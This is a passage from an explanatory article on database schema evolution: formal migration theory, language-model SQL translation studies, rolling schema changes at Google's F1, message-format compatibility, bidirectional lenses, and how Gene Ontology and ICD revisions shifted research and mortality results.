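| *n₂* | Sam | Miller | $150 |
| *n₃* | Sue | Smith | $300 |
| *n₄* | Carl | Pratt | $200 |

The Greek letters also serve as a mnemonic in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), where Σ stands for summing up data and Π, as in "product", stands for pairing it.

Sue and Alice each have two rows in the Σ version, because nothing in the old data proves that the Alice Jones in T1 is the one in T2. If somebody later confirms that she is, the database can equate *s₃* with $100 and *n₁* with 198-877. Mathematically, Σ is the left adjoint of the pullback, which means that for every old database *I* and new database *J*,

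Hom(Σ_*F*(*I*), *J*) ≅ Hom(*I*, Δ_*F*(*J*)).

Here Hom(*A*, *B*) is the set of structure-preserving maps from the rows of *A* to the rows of *B*. Each such map from the old data *I* to the pulled-back *J* corresponds to exactly one map from Σ_*F*(*I*) to *J*. The Σ version therefore adds only what the old data and the schema mapping *F* require.

Neither method restores the original tables after a round trip. Pulling back the joined table gives a T1 without Bob and a T2 without Sam or Carl. Pulling back the seven-row table gives a T1 with seven people, four of whom have placeholders instead of numbers. As Spivak explains, round trips preserve everything only if the mapping is an equivalence of categories, which roughly means that the two schemas can express the same data in different layouts.

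In this example, he obtains an equivalence by adding a column to each old table that links every row to its partner in the other table, and declaring that the two links are inverses. Everyone in T1 must then also be in T2, and vice versa. The migration becomes lossless because the old schema now excludes cases like Bob's. No better migration method could have made it lossless for the original tables.

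### Certain answers

A query on the seven-row table has to deal with unknown salaries somehow. The usual approach in database theory is to return only certain answers, which *Temporal Data Exchange* (2016) defines as the rows that belong to the answer whichever solution one uses. A solution is any new database that fits both the old data and the mapping, so it is one admissible way of completing the data. In symbols, the certain answers to a query *q* are the intersection of its answers over all solutions:

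certain(*q*, *I*) = ⋂ { *q*(*J*) : *J* is a solution for *I* }.

Bob and Sue are certain answers to a query for people named Smith. Sam, Sue and Carl are certain answers to a query for people who earn more than $120. Bob might earn more than $120 too, but he is not a certain answer because some solutions give him less. If every solution gives him a salary, though, he is a certain answer to a query for people who earn either more than $120 or at most $120.

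The same idea works for old queries on new data, where the candidates are all the old databases that could have produced the new one. After a plain merge of `cur` and `old`, any of the botany drafts might have come from `old`, so the query for the current text has no certain answer. Its empty result means that the current text can't be determined, but a program might display it as if the article didn't exist. Software that relies on certain answers therefore needs to distinguish "none" from "unknown".

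When a query only combines conditions with "and" and "or", the software can run it on a universal solution instead of checking every solution. A universal solution is a most general completion, with placeholders like those in the Σ version. The software treats each placeholder as a separate value and discards any answer that contains one. For a broad class of mappings, this takes polynomial time in the amount of data. But *Temporal Data Exchange* also reports that the problem becomes coNP-complete for queries with more than one inequality, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

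Queries with "not" raise a different problem, because they can lose answers even when the data is copied perfectly. Suppose a migration copies a complete list of committee members, unchanged, into a new database. A query for employees who sit on no committee should give the same answer as before. But the standard definition allows a solution to contain extra rows, so for each employee, some solution adds a committee membership. As a result, no employee is a certain answer.

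According to *Querying Data Exchange Settings Beyond Positive Queries* (2023), earlier attempts to fix this either gave counterintuitive answers or made query answering undecidable, even for the most important kinds of mapping. The paper proposes a new definition that makes a closed-world assumption. Finding exact answers is still undecidable in general, but it is coNP-complete for mappings whose rules are weakly acyclic, a condition that prevents them from generating new placeholders forever. For those mappings, software can compute approximate answers in polynomial time.

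### Migrations by language models

PRISM can help only if somebody uses its operators to describe the revision. A language model can write the migration or the new query directly from the old code and a description of the new system, but it can't guarantee that the result is equivalent.

Some of the best evidence comes from moves between two companies' versions of SQL, where the schema stays much the same. Emani, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon*, describe a Microsoft system for making these moves. One of their examples is `MOD(mycol, 10)`, which gives the remainder after division by ten in IBM's Informix. The obvious translation for Microsoft's database is `mycol % 10`. The two agree for whole numbers, but Informix discards the decimals before dividing, so 12.7 gives 2 in Informix and 2.7 in Microsoft's database.

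Most of the models that Emani and colleagues tried made this mistake, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, strong reasoning models at the time. They corrected it once they saw that the two queries gave different results on sample data. No program can decide in general whether two SQL queries are equivalent, so the obvious check is to run both. Companies often won't share their data, so Horizon creates its own. It puts two random rows in each table, and if a query returns nothing, a language model suggests further rows that should produce a result. Agreement on these few rows is useful evidence but not proof, since two random whole numbers would not have revealed the `MOD` error.

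Horizon first uses a conventional rule-based translator. It then gives the model the whole script, with instructions to change only the parts that the translator couldn't finish, and a separate check flags any other edits. Emani and colleagues tested this on scripts from a production test suite, using GPT-4o and a parser that reports syntax errors back to the model:

| What the rule-based translator reported | Scripts | Equivalent with rules alone | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o and parser |
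|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 74 | 5% | 74% | 76% |
| Warnings and errors | 9 | 11% | 11% | 33% |
| Warnings | 30 | 33% | 40% | 47% |

GPT-4o helped most where the translator had failed outright, and much less with warnings, which typically mark differences between the two systems that need a complicated workaround. Newer models would probably do better, but they would need the same checks. Narasayya and Chaudhuri, also at Microsoft, had language models rewrite real queries on companies' private databases to run faster. The rewrites showed promise, but it was hard to check that they were equivalent to the originals, and this was a major obstacle to using them even though the schema hadn't changed.

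When the schema does change, missing columns are among the stronger predictors of failure. Daviran and Rafiei (2026), in *How Far Can They Map?*, analysed more than 100,000 queries from *SQL-Exchange* (2025), a project that adapts existing queries to unfamiliar databases. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, had translated the queries. A translation was less likely to run or to make sense the more columns in the original query had no compatible counterpart in the target database. For GPT-4o mini, the correlations were between −0.27 and −0.31, which is modest but among the strongest they found.

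The models also simplified or restructured the query in 13% to 33% of cases, and did so more often when columns were missing. A simplified query may run without error but answer a different question. This test is harsher than an ordinary migration because the source and target databases were often about different subjects. Daviran and Rafiei suggest using features such as the number of unmatched columns to predict problems and trigger a fallback. An administrator could count those columns before asking a model to translate any queries.

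Models that move data can lose it in a similar way. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) describes agents that write scripts to move data from ordinary tables into MongoDB, a database that stores documents. An agent may overlook columns in a wide table or omit a table it considers obsolete. A separate program therefore looks for the most likely destination of every old column and flags any value it can't find. The process filters out false alarms, such as values the agent deliberately reformatted, and a reviewer examines only the genuine losses. The reviewer and the agent then revise the new schema and repeat the migration until they have accounted for every old table.

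Good scores on a migration test don't necessarily show that a model understands the code. *Fine-tuned LLM-based Code Migration Framework* (2025) reported that language models clearly outperformed Ora2PG, a conventional tool for migrating Oracle databases to PostgreSQL. But its measures included textual overlap with a reference translation, and a wrong translation can overlap almost completely with the right one. The two versions of the `MOD` query, for example, differ only in a short conversion to whole numbers.

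In November 2026 the same group published *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, an audit of an agent that was supposed to improve with experience. A program that copied the answer to the most similar training example did better than every system that used a language model. According to the paper, migration code is very repetitive, which may explain this result. Without this comparison, the agent's results might have looked like evidence of learning.

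Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes using a coding agent in a migration meant to retire two datasets that about 1,800 data pipelines used directly. Engineers first gave the agent instructions adapted from a guide for human engineers. The agent had to guess which new field corresponded to which old one, and it often guessed wrong. It produced solid results across most of the target code only after the engineers listed every correspondence in tables.

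The engineers told the agent to leave a field alone if the right replacement depended on how a team used the data, and to add a comment linking to the guide. This resembles the difference between `replaced_by` and `consider` in an ontology. The agent's changes went out as 240 requests for the teams to review, and Spotify estimates that the project saved about ten weeks of engineering work. The project left out pipelines in one programming framework because they varied too much between teams. The other pipelines rarely had automated tests, so the agent couldn't check its own work and each team had to test the changes by hand before accepting them.

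## How can a schema change while old and new programs keep running?

While Spotify's teams were reviewing the agent's changes, some pipelines still used the old datasets and others used the new ones. Most large systems go through a period like this when a schema changes. Even a single website usually runs many copies of the same program, and a rolling deployment replaces them a few at a time to keep the site up. During the deployment, the schema has to support both the old and new code (Raghuvanshi, 2026).

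Suppose a university wants to rename the column `office` in its `employee` table to `room`. If an administrator renames it first, every copy of the old program fails. If the developers deploy the new program first, it fails because `room` doesn't exist yet. Doing both at once doesn't solve the problem either. *Proto Best Practices*, a guide to the widely used message format Protocol Buffers, warns that programs never update at exactly the same time and that one may be rolled back to its previous version. Rolling back the university's program would also mean undoing the rename.

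### Expand, migrate and contract

Developers usually split such a change into three phases. They expand the schema by adding the new structure next to the old one, migrate the data and programs, and contract the schema by removing the old structure. Santos, in *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)*, credits the idea to Joshua Kerievsky and traces it to a 2010 talk. Taylor Barnett of PlanetScale, a database company, divides the process into six steps, which sysdesign-wiki's *Backward compatible database changes* (2026) summarises. For the office column, they work like this:

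| Step | Programs write to | Programs read from | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand: add an empty column `room` | `office` | `office` | Drop `room` |
| 2. Migrate: deploy a program that writes to both columns | Both | `office` | Redeploy the original program |
| 3. Copy the existing values into `room` | Both | `office` | Redeploy the original program |
| 4. Deploy a program that reads the new column | Both | `room` | Redeploy any earlier program |
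| 5. Contract: deploy a program that stops writing to `office` | `room` | `room` | Redeploy the program from step 4; earlier ones would read outdated values |
| 6. Drop `office` | `room` | `room` | Rebuild `office` first |

Hodgson (2023) calls step 2 a dual write. Every running instance of the program must be doing it before step 3 begins. Otherwise, an old instance could record an employee's move in `office` alone after the copying process had passed that row, and nobody would notice the outdated value in `room` until step 4. The copying process also has to skip any row that has changed since being read, or it could overwrite a new room number with an old one.

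Rollback is easy through step 4, because `office` is still up to date. After step 5, when an employee moves, the new number is stored only in `room`, and the original program would show the old number without an error. After step 6, that program fails. The administrator can still rebuild `office` from `room`, because a rename loses no data, but a change that can't be fully reversed would need a backup.

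Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern?* places the removal of the old structure last, once nothing depends on it. Administrators inside one company can look for queries that still mention `office`, but the editors of a published ontology have no comparable way to know when removal is safe.

### Google's intermediate states

Some schema changes can corrupt data even though no program has to change its queries. One example is adding an index, a sorted list that lets a database find rows without searching a whole table. The new index doesn't change any table or column that a query mentions.

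Rae, Rollins and colleagues, in *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (2013), show how this goes wrong in F1, the database behind Google's advertising business. Hundreds of F1 servers share the same stored data, but each keeps its own copy of the schema and loads a new version at a different time. Nobody has a reliable list of the running servers, so administrators can't switch them all at once. If they add an index on `office` in one step, this can happen:

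1. Server B, which has the new schema, adds an employee called Ana in office 12. It stores her row and an index entry for it.
2. Server A, which still has the old schema, deletes Ana's row. It doesn't know about the index, so it leaves the entry in place.
3. A query that reads only the index reports that Ana is in office 12.

The opposite error can also happen. If server A adds Ben, it creates no index entry, so queries that use the index miss him. Both errors remain after every server has loaded the new schema.

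F1 avoids them by taking the index through two intermediate states:

| State of the index | Servers remove entries | Servers add entries | Queries use the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | No | No |
| Delete-only | Yes | No | No |
| Write-only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At any moment, the servers may be in at most two neighbouring states. While some are in "absent" and others in "delete-only", no server adds index entries, so none can be left behind. Once some servers reach "write-only" and start adding entries, all the others can already remove them. When every server is in "write-only", a background process adds the missing entries for older rows, and queries can use the index only after it finishes. Skipping "delete-only" would bring back the error with Ana, and skipping "write-only" would bring back the one with Ben.

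Rae and colleagues state the general condition formally. Write *d* ⊨ *S* for "database *d* is consistent with schema *S*", and op<sub>*S*</sub> for any operation by a server using *S*. A change from *S₁* to *S₂* is safe if, for every *d* consistent with both schemas,

op<sub>*S₁*</sub>(*d*) ⊨ *S₂* and op<sub>*S₂*</sub>(*d*) ⊨ *S₁*.

The condition is symmetric, so administrators can safely remove an index by going through the states in reverse. By working out this model, the team also found two subtle bugs in the system Google was already running.

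F1 enforces the limit of two versions by giving each server a lease on its schema, typically for several minutes. A server that can't renew its lease shuts down, and the database rejects writes based on an expired lease. Administrators publish at most one new schema per lease period, so a working server is never more than one version behind. A schema change that needs no background copying takes 10 to 20 minutes.

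Rae and colleagues measured the cost from the logs of about 1,500 servers, which went through 19 schema changes in roughly ten weeks:

| Response time | No change under way | During a change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median query | 2.84 ms | 2.94 ms | +3.5% |
| 99th-percentile query | 170 ms | 178 ms | +4.5% |
| Median write | 107 ms | 179 ms | +67% |
| 99th-percentile write | 966 ms | 1,077 ms | +11.5% |

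Queries barely slowed down, but the typical write took much longer. These measurements compare different periods, so some of the difference may come from a different mix of work. Google evidently found the slowdown acceptable, since it made hundreds of schema changes this way without downtime. The design of CockroachDB (2015), another distributed database, adopted the same states and two-version limit.

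F1's method protects the stored data but doesn't rewrite queries. A program that still queries a deleted column will fail, so developers also need a process like expand, migrate and contract.

### Compatibility checks on messages

Programs also exchange data as messages, which may stay in a queue or log long after the program that wrote them has gone. In Apache Kafka, a system for storing streams of messages, programs called producers write the messages and others called consumers read them. Confluent, a company that sells Kafka software, provides a schema registry that compares each new message schema with earlier ones and rejects it if it breaks the chosen rule. In Avro, one of the formats it supports, the main options are:

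| Mode | Guarantee | Permitted changes | Who upgrades first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | New consumers can read old messages | Add an optional field or remove any field | Consumers |
| Forward | Old consumers can read new messages | Add any field or remove an optional one | Producers |
| Full | Both of the above | Add or remove an optional field | Either |

"Backward" compatibility has a narrower meaning here than for ontologies, because it protects old data but leaves old programs to "forward" compatibility. An ontology's users generally want both, so "full" compatibility is the closest equivalent to what "backward" means for ontologies.

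By default, the registry checks only that new consumers can read messages written with the previous version. Suppose version 1 of a staff message has no `office` field, version 2 adds one with the default value "unknown", and version 3 keeps the field but removes the default. Version 3 can read version 2's messages, which all contain an office, and version 2 can read version 1's by filling in "unknown". But version 3 can't read version 1's messages. Confluent's "transitive" modes catch this by comparing each new schema with every earlier one.

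Defaults can also introduce false information. One of Confluent's examples adds a `favorite_color` field with the default "green". The change passes the check, but a new consumer will read green as the favorite color of everyone who registered before the change.

Other changes pass the standard checks and still corrupt what consumers read. Avro stores a decimal as a whole number, and the schema specifies where the decimal point goes. If a developer changes the schema from two decimal places to three, consumers read a stored 12.34 as 1.234. A date stored as 19,723 days after the start of 1970 can turn into a time about 19.7 seconds after it, because the consumer now reads the number as milliseconds.

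Confluent offers a stricter policy that rejects these changes, although developers can override it. Reversing an overridden change isn't safe either, because messages written in the meantime use the new interpretation. Even the stricter policy checks only types and formats. If a `salary` field switches from yearly to monthly pay, the schema can stay the same while every consumer misreads the new messages.

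### Why retired field numbers stay retired

Protocol Buffers identifies each field in its binary messages by a number, so developers can rename a field without affecting old messages. But they must never give a deleted field's number to a new field. Suppose field 3 of an employee message used to hold a home phone number. If a developer deletes that field and later uses 3 for an office phone number, a program reading an old log will treat home numbers as office numbers and might publish them in the staff directory.

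Nothing in the message reveals which definition its producer used. Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (proto 3)* lists leaked personal data and corruption among the possible results, and calls an error while reading the message the "best case scenario". It tells developers to reserve the old number, and preferably the old name too:

```
message Employee {
  reserved 3;
  reserved "home_phone";
  string name = 1;
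  string office = 2;
  string office_phone = 4;
}
```

If anyone now tries to use 3 for a new field, the compiler, which turns this definition into program code, reports an error. This enforces Cimino's ban on reusing codes, but only if the person who deleted the field remembered to reserve its number. The compiler also doesn't stop anyone from keeping a number while changing what the field means.

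### Keeping several versions live

Expand, migrate and contract depends on the old programs eventually being retired. If they stay in use, the database has to keep several schemas available over the same data. A view such as `cur` lets old programs read new tables, but if they also need to write, the translation has to work in both directions.

Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, call such a two-way translation a lens. It consists of two functions. *get* computes a simplified view *a* from the full data *c*, and *put* combines an edited view with the original data to produce updated data. They have to obey two laws:

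*put*(*get*(*c*), *c*) = *c*

*get*(*put*(*a*, *c*)) = *a*

The first law requires that saving an unedited view changes nothing. The second requires that anyone who saves an edit and reopens the view sees that edit. Foster and colleagues give the example of an address book with phone numbers and web addresses, and a view that shows only the phone numbers. If somebody changes Pat's phone number, *put* takes Pat's web address from the original data. If somebody adds Jo, there is no web address to keep, so the lens inserts a default.

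*Living in Parallel Realities* (Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues, 2016) describes InVerDa, a system that applies similar laws to whole databases. In the paper's example, a desktop program, TasKy, stores every task with its author and a priority. A phone app, Do!, has a schema without priorities and lists only the tasks whose priority is 1. If a user adds a task in Do!, it appears in TasKy with priority 1.

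The administrator can store the data in either layout. If it is in the Do! layout, a task with priority 2 has no place in the app's only table, so InVerDa keeps it in a hidden auxiliary table. Let *f* translate a database from the old layout to the new one, including any auxiliary tables, and let *g* translate it back. InVerDa's operators guarantee that, for every old database *x* and new database *y*, the tables that users can see satisfy

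*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* and *f*(*g*(*y*)) = *y*.

This works even for operators that would lose data in PRISM, because InVerDa stores whatever one of the layouts can't express.

Translating between TasKy and its next version took 359 lines of handwritten SQL, compared with three lines in InVerDa's language. The code that InVerDa generated was at most 4% slower than the handwritten code. Translation itself slowed access more, since reading a version whose layout matched the stored data was up to twice as fast as reading another version.

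Herrmann and colleagues also recreated the 171 MediaWiki versions that Curino's team had used, and made data written in any version visible in all the others. Reading speeds differed by a factor of up to about 100 depending on which layout the data was stored in. The tests ran a prototype on one computer, and InVerDa did not yet handle changes to constraints.

### When no central database exists

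The research group Ink & Switch faced a harder case with programs that run on people's own computers and share documents directly, because nobody can make all the users upgrade. In an example from its *Project Cambria*, a new version copies a document's `authors` list to a field called `contributors` and deletes the original. If a collaborator's old program then creates `authors` again, the new program will copy that list over `contributors` and erase the names already there.

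Cambria is a library of lenses for such programs, and Ink & Switch tested it by building an issue tracker. At first, each task was either complete or not. A later version had three states, "todo", "in progress" and "done", and the old version showed the first two as an empty checkbox. If a user of the old version ticks a task that is in progress and then unticks it, Cambria sets it to "todo", so the team loses the record that somebody had started work. Ink & Switch acknowledge that hand-written conversions like this one don't meet the formal definition of a lens.

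Another change allowed a task to have several assignees. The old version shows only the first, so a task assigned to Alice and Bob appears to be Alice's alone. If a user of the old version removes Alice, Cambria could clear the whole list, which would unassign Bob without the user knowing he was there. Or it could remove only Alice, and the user would be surprised to see Bob's name replace hers. Cambria's actual implementation was worse, because the old version showed no assignee while the new one still showed Bob, and the next name entered in the old version overwrote his.

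Ink & Switch's early prototypes translated each edit into every known schema as soon as a user made it, which caused trouble when somebody later added another schema. Ink & Switch then began storing each edit in its original form, labelled with its author's schema, and translating it only when another program reads it. A new version can then interpret old edits if it has the right lenses. However, opening a document may require reconstructing it in several older schemas, and Ink & Switch had not formally measured the slowdown.

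## How much did results shift when ontologies were revised?

Revising an ontology can change what people conclude from their data even if every program still runs and every identifier remains valid. Biologists have measured this effect for the Gene Ontology by repeating old analyses with successive versions. Government statisticians have measured it for causes of death by coding the same death certificates under two classifications.

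### How enrichment analysis works

Most of the Gene Ontology studies concern enrichment analysis, the search for terms that are unusually common in a list of genes. Suppose an experiment picks *n* genes out of *N*, and *K* of the *N* genes have a certain annotation. If the annotation had nothing to do with the experiment, the probability of finding it on at least *k* of the chosen genes would be

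*P*(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ<sub>*i* ≥ *k*</sub> C(*K*, *i*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *i*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If this probability is very low, the term counts as enriched. The software tests thousands of terms, so it also corrects for the ones that would look enriched by luck.

For one real gene list, the result depended heavily on *K*. In *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) studied 967 genes whose activity changes during influenza. Biologists have known since 1981 that an infected body produces interferon-gamma, a signalling protein, so "response to interferon-gamma" should be enriched in the list. But until 2011 only 15 human genes had that annotation (*K* = 15), and two of them were on the list. With a background of 20,000 genes (a round number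 for illustration), two or more would appear by chance about 16% of the time, so finding two was unremarkable.

By 2012 the term had 87 genes. If the same proportion were on the list, there would be about 12, and the probability of getting that many by chance would be roughly one in a thousand. The term did become significant with the 2012 version, although the influenza data had not changed. Tomczak and colleagues think the extra annotations came from research prompted by the 2009 influenza pandemic.

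### Terms, structure and annotations

The answer can change because of the terms, the links between them, or the annotations. "Response to interferon-gamma" did not exist until March 2008, so no earlier analysis could have returned it, and for the next few years it had too few annotations to matter. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (2014) supplies the other two examples in this table:

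| What changed | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Editors added "response to interferon-gamma" in 2008 | Analyses could return it for the first time |
| Structure | Editors removed one link between a DNA-binding function and the process of transcription in 2011 | About 2,500 annotations to transcription disappeared |
| Annotations | A rat database updated its table of protein identifiers in 2011 | About 20,000 annotations to rat proteins disappeared |

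The link had let software infer that any protein with the DNA-binding function takes part in transcription. Editors removed it because some of those proteins are not directly involved. The loss of the rat annotations, by contrast, did not reflect any new biological knowledge.

An annotation could also be removed without being wrong. When editors expanded the terms for apoptosis, a form of cell death, curators moved many annotations to more specific terms. These moves lost no information, because a gene annotated to a specific term still counts towards the broader terms above it. A simple count of removed annotations would still include them.

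### A reassuring study and a worrying one

In *Impact of ontology evolution on functional analyses*, Groß, Hartung and colleagues (2012) reran two published analyses of genes that show signs of natural selection, one for rodents and one for primates. They compared the enriched terms from the 2007 and 2010 versions using the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared terms divided by the combined length of the two lists. The rodent genes had 23 enriched terms in 2007. Eight of these remained in 2010 and no new ones appeared, so the score was 2 × 8 / (23 + 8) = 0.52.

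Groß and colleagues also updated the ontology and the annotations separately:

| Gene list | Both updated | Only the ontology | Only the annotations | Both updated, related terms grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Primates | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1 |

New annotations caused most of the change for rodents, and the new ontology caused most of it for primates. The primate results were more stable when both were updated than when only the ontology was updated, so some of the changes must have offset each other. A laboratory that updates the ontology but keeps old annotations may therefore disturb its results more than one that updates both.

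The study's conclusion that enrichment results are "surprisingly stable" is based on the last column. Groß and colleagues grouped enriched terms that were directly linked in the ontology, and counted a group as preserved if it shared at least one term with a group in the other version. This test is generous, since one rodent group, "response to stimulus", lost 13 terms and still passed. The broad interpretation mostly survived, but a biologist who had chosen one of those 13 terms for further experiments would have had less reason to continue.

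Tomczak and colleagues reached a much less comfortable conclusion from a larger collection, made up of 104 analyses of 92 diseases with data from more than 23,000 human samples. They reran each one with yearly versions from 2004 to 2015 and compared the enriched terms with those from March 2015. Their consistency measure was the Jaccard index, the number of terms in both lists divided by the number in either:

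*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

With the annotations fixed at January 2015, the 2004 ontology gave a median score of 0.27. Old annotations lowered the score more. With the ontology fixed at January 2015, every set of annotations up to 2010 gave a median between 0.038 and 0.1. Two lists of 50 terms with a score of 0.1 share only about nine terms.

The choice of measure explains little of the gap between the two studies. The rodent result of 0.52 on the Dice scale equals 0.35 on the Jaccard scale, which is still far above 0.1. The time span matters more, because Groß and colleagues compared versions at most four years from 2007, whereas Tomczak and colleagues covered more than a decade, during which small yearly changes built up. Tomczak and colleagues also gave no credit for related terms. Doing so would have raised some of their scores.

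Scores can also be low because the early analyses found very little. The influenza genes had four enriched terms in 2004 and 112 in 2015, when the ontology and annotations changed together. Even if all four had survived, the score could have been at most 4/112, or 0.04. The pancreatic cancer genes had no enriched terms in 2004 and 81 in 2015. Researchers using the early versions would more often have missed a biological process than reported one that later vanished. Missing a process is also a problem, and Tomczak and colleagues worry that people discarded good influenza data as inconclusive.

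Some results appeared or disappeared over time. "Cell cycle" had been a term since 2001, and its importance in cancer was well established, but it did not become significant for the lung and pancreatic cancer genes until 2008. It later lost significance for lung cancer but remained significant for pancreatic cancer.

Tomczak and colleagues used the 2015 version as their reference, so the scores were bound to rise as the other versions approached that date. The rise is not evidence that the 2015 results were correct. The influenza example is better evidence of improvement, because biologists knew about interferon-gamma from other research. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) describes another study, in which Clarke and colleagues used benchmark data with known expected answers. Enrichment analysis did better on these benchmarks with newer versions,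 although they covered only parts of the ontology.

### Well-studied genes dominate the annotations

Tomczak and colleagues also found that 58% of the annotations in 2015 belonged to 16% of human protein-coding genes. A third of the genes had no annotations. These figures exclude annotations that software had assigned without a curator's judgement, but including them changed the result only slightly, to 69% of annotations on 27% of genes.

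A gene without annotations can't make any term significant, however important it is to the disease. Tomczak and colleagues mention a set of 11 genes that can reveal sepsis days before doctors diagnose it. Seven of them had fewer than ten papers each in a major gene database, while the cancer gene TP53 had more than 7,700. The imbalance tends to persist because researchers decide which genes to study next using enrichment results, which favour genes that already have many annotations.

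Across the yearly versions, consistency correlated strongly (0.984) with the share of genes that had more than ten annotations. Tomczak and colleagues expect results to become more stable as biologists characterise more genes. That is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other, because both quantities rose over time.

The Gene Ontology project has since released a reviewed set of annotations for 84% of human protein-coding genes. The set combines experimental findings from related genes in many species. According to Aleksander and colleagues, using only this set greatly reduces the number of enriched terms while still finding the relevant ones. So two laboratories can get different lists of terms from the same genes on the same day if they use different annotations.

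### Later reruns

GOTrack, a web server for tracking these changes, lets a user enter a list of genes from one of nine species and see how its enriched terms vary across past versions. Pitarch and colleagues report that its developers tested 2,500 human gene lists and found that the results were stable over time for half of them. This is more reassuring than the disease study because it covers far more lists, but a biologist with a single old result has no better than even odds that it is stable.

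*Exploring the Evolution of the Gene Ontology*, by Chen, Takes and colleagues, examined a widely cited 2020 study that identified 332 interactions between human proteins and proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19. The study used enrichment analysis to suggest what each viral protein does in the cell. Its analysis tool contained Gene Ontology data from 2017, and the researchers reported the tool's version but not the data's.

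Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from 2017, from March 2020 and from September 2023. For each of 17 viral proteins, they compared the top 20 terms. Their Jaccard scores translate into these numbers of shared terms:

| Viral protein | Shared by 2017 and 2020 | Shared by 2017 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nsp9 | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Nsp2 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Nsp12 | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
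| N | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Median of all 17 | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Using up-to-date data in 2020 would typically have replaced a quarter of the leading terms. The results for Nsp12 and N were closer to their 2017 values in 2023 than in 2020, so results don't always move steadily further from where they started.

Counting only the top 20 terms exaggerates some of these changes, because a term that slips to 21st place counts as lost. Some replacements were also close in meaning. For Nsp9, the 2017 terms included RNA transport, and later ones included nuclear transport and the location of RNA. Still, RNA transport and nuclear transport could lead a virologist to different experiments.

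Aleksander and colleagues now warn users that changes to the ontology may affect their results, and ask them to cite the exact release. Tomczak and colleagues recommend also publishing the gene list in a machine-readable format. Anyone with the list and the archived releases can then repeat the old analysis and find out whether a difference in results comes from the data or the ontology.

### The same terms with half the links

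A revision can keep most of an ontology's identifiers and still change much of its structure. *Structural Changes in Gene Ontology Reveal Modular and Complex Representations* (Valverde, Vidiella and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 versions of the Gene Ontology from 2009 to 2024. When editors reorganised the branch for parts of the cell in late 2019, it kept 96% of its terms but lost about half of its "is a" links.

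The editors had removed broad terms such as "cell part", "membrane part" and "organelle part", which had connected much of the upper hierarchy, and put most of the branch under two headings, "cellular anatomical entity" and "protein-containing complex". This changed many of the broader terms that a gene's annotation counts towards, but a program that checked only whether its identifiers were still valid would have found almost nothing wrong.

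The reorganisation also affected measures of how similar two terms are, which biologists use to predict what unfamiliar genes do. One such measure compares the more specific terms below each one. It gave "vesicle coat" and "clathrin coat" a similarity of 0.78 in 2017. After the reorganisation, a few highly connected terms dominated the scores across the branch. Valverde and colleagues warn that similarity scores between genes may shift as a result, which could alter how researchers group or rank genes linked to a disease.

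The loss of half the links overstates the change, because Valverde and colleagues counted only "is a" links, and the editors had replaced some of these with explicit "part of" links. Software that follows both kinds would have kept more of the old connections. The study did not rerun any gene analyses, so it does not show how many published conclusions the reorganisation would change. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern over a longer period. Between 2015 and 2021, the overlap in links was only 35% for this branch, compared with 65% for each of the other two.

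### Coding the same deaths twice

Health statisticians can't avoid new versions of the International Classification of Diseases, but they need to know whether a disease is becoming more common or only its coding has changed. Their solution is double coding, in which they assign causes to the same deaths under both versions. For each cause *i*, they then calculate a comparability ratio:

*C<sub>i</sub>* = (deaths from cause *i* under the new version) / (deaths from cause *i* under the old version).

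American death statistics moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 1999. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, recoded about 1.85 million death certificates from 1996, or 80% of that year's deaths, under ICD-10. Because the same certificates were coded under both systems, any difference in the totals had to come from the classification, its rules or the software that applied them.

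| Cause | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.6957 | Coders more often treat it as a consequence of another condition |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | Deaths moving in and out nearly balance |
| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 1.1949 | It now takes precedence over pneumonia, and includes septic shock |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | "Alzheimer's-type dementia" now counts |

The 30% drop in deaths attributed to pneumonia came mainly from a change in the rule for choosing the underlying cause, the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death. If a certificate listed both pneumonia and a stroke, ICD-9 coders might choose pneumonia, while ICD-10 coders would choose the stroke, since pneumonia often follows one. The meaning of "pneumonia" had little to do with the drop, and the study could pair a block of old codes for it with a block of new ones. Even an accurate map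 between the two sets of codes would not have predicted the drop.

ICD-10 broadened the category of Alzheimer's disease. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis, so coders filed a death from "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's was enough. Recoding the 1996 deaths under ICD-10 raised Alzheimer's from outside the ten leading causes of death to eighth place, and chronic liver disease dropped off the list.

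To compare years on either side of the switch, a statistician multiplies the old count by the ratio. Influenza and pneumonia together had a ratio of 0.6982. They caused 91,871 deaths in 1998 under ICD-9, and 63,686 in 1999 under ICD-10, according to preliminary figures. This looks like a fall of 30.7% in one year. The corrected figure for 1998 is

91,871 × 0.6982 ≈ 64,144,

so the real fall was only about 0.7%. Without the correction, a health department might have credited a vaccination campaign with saving 28,000 lives.

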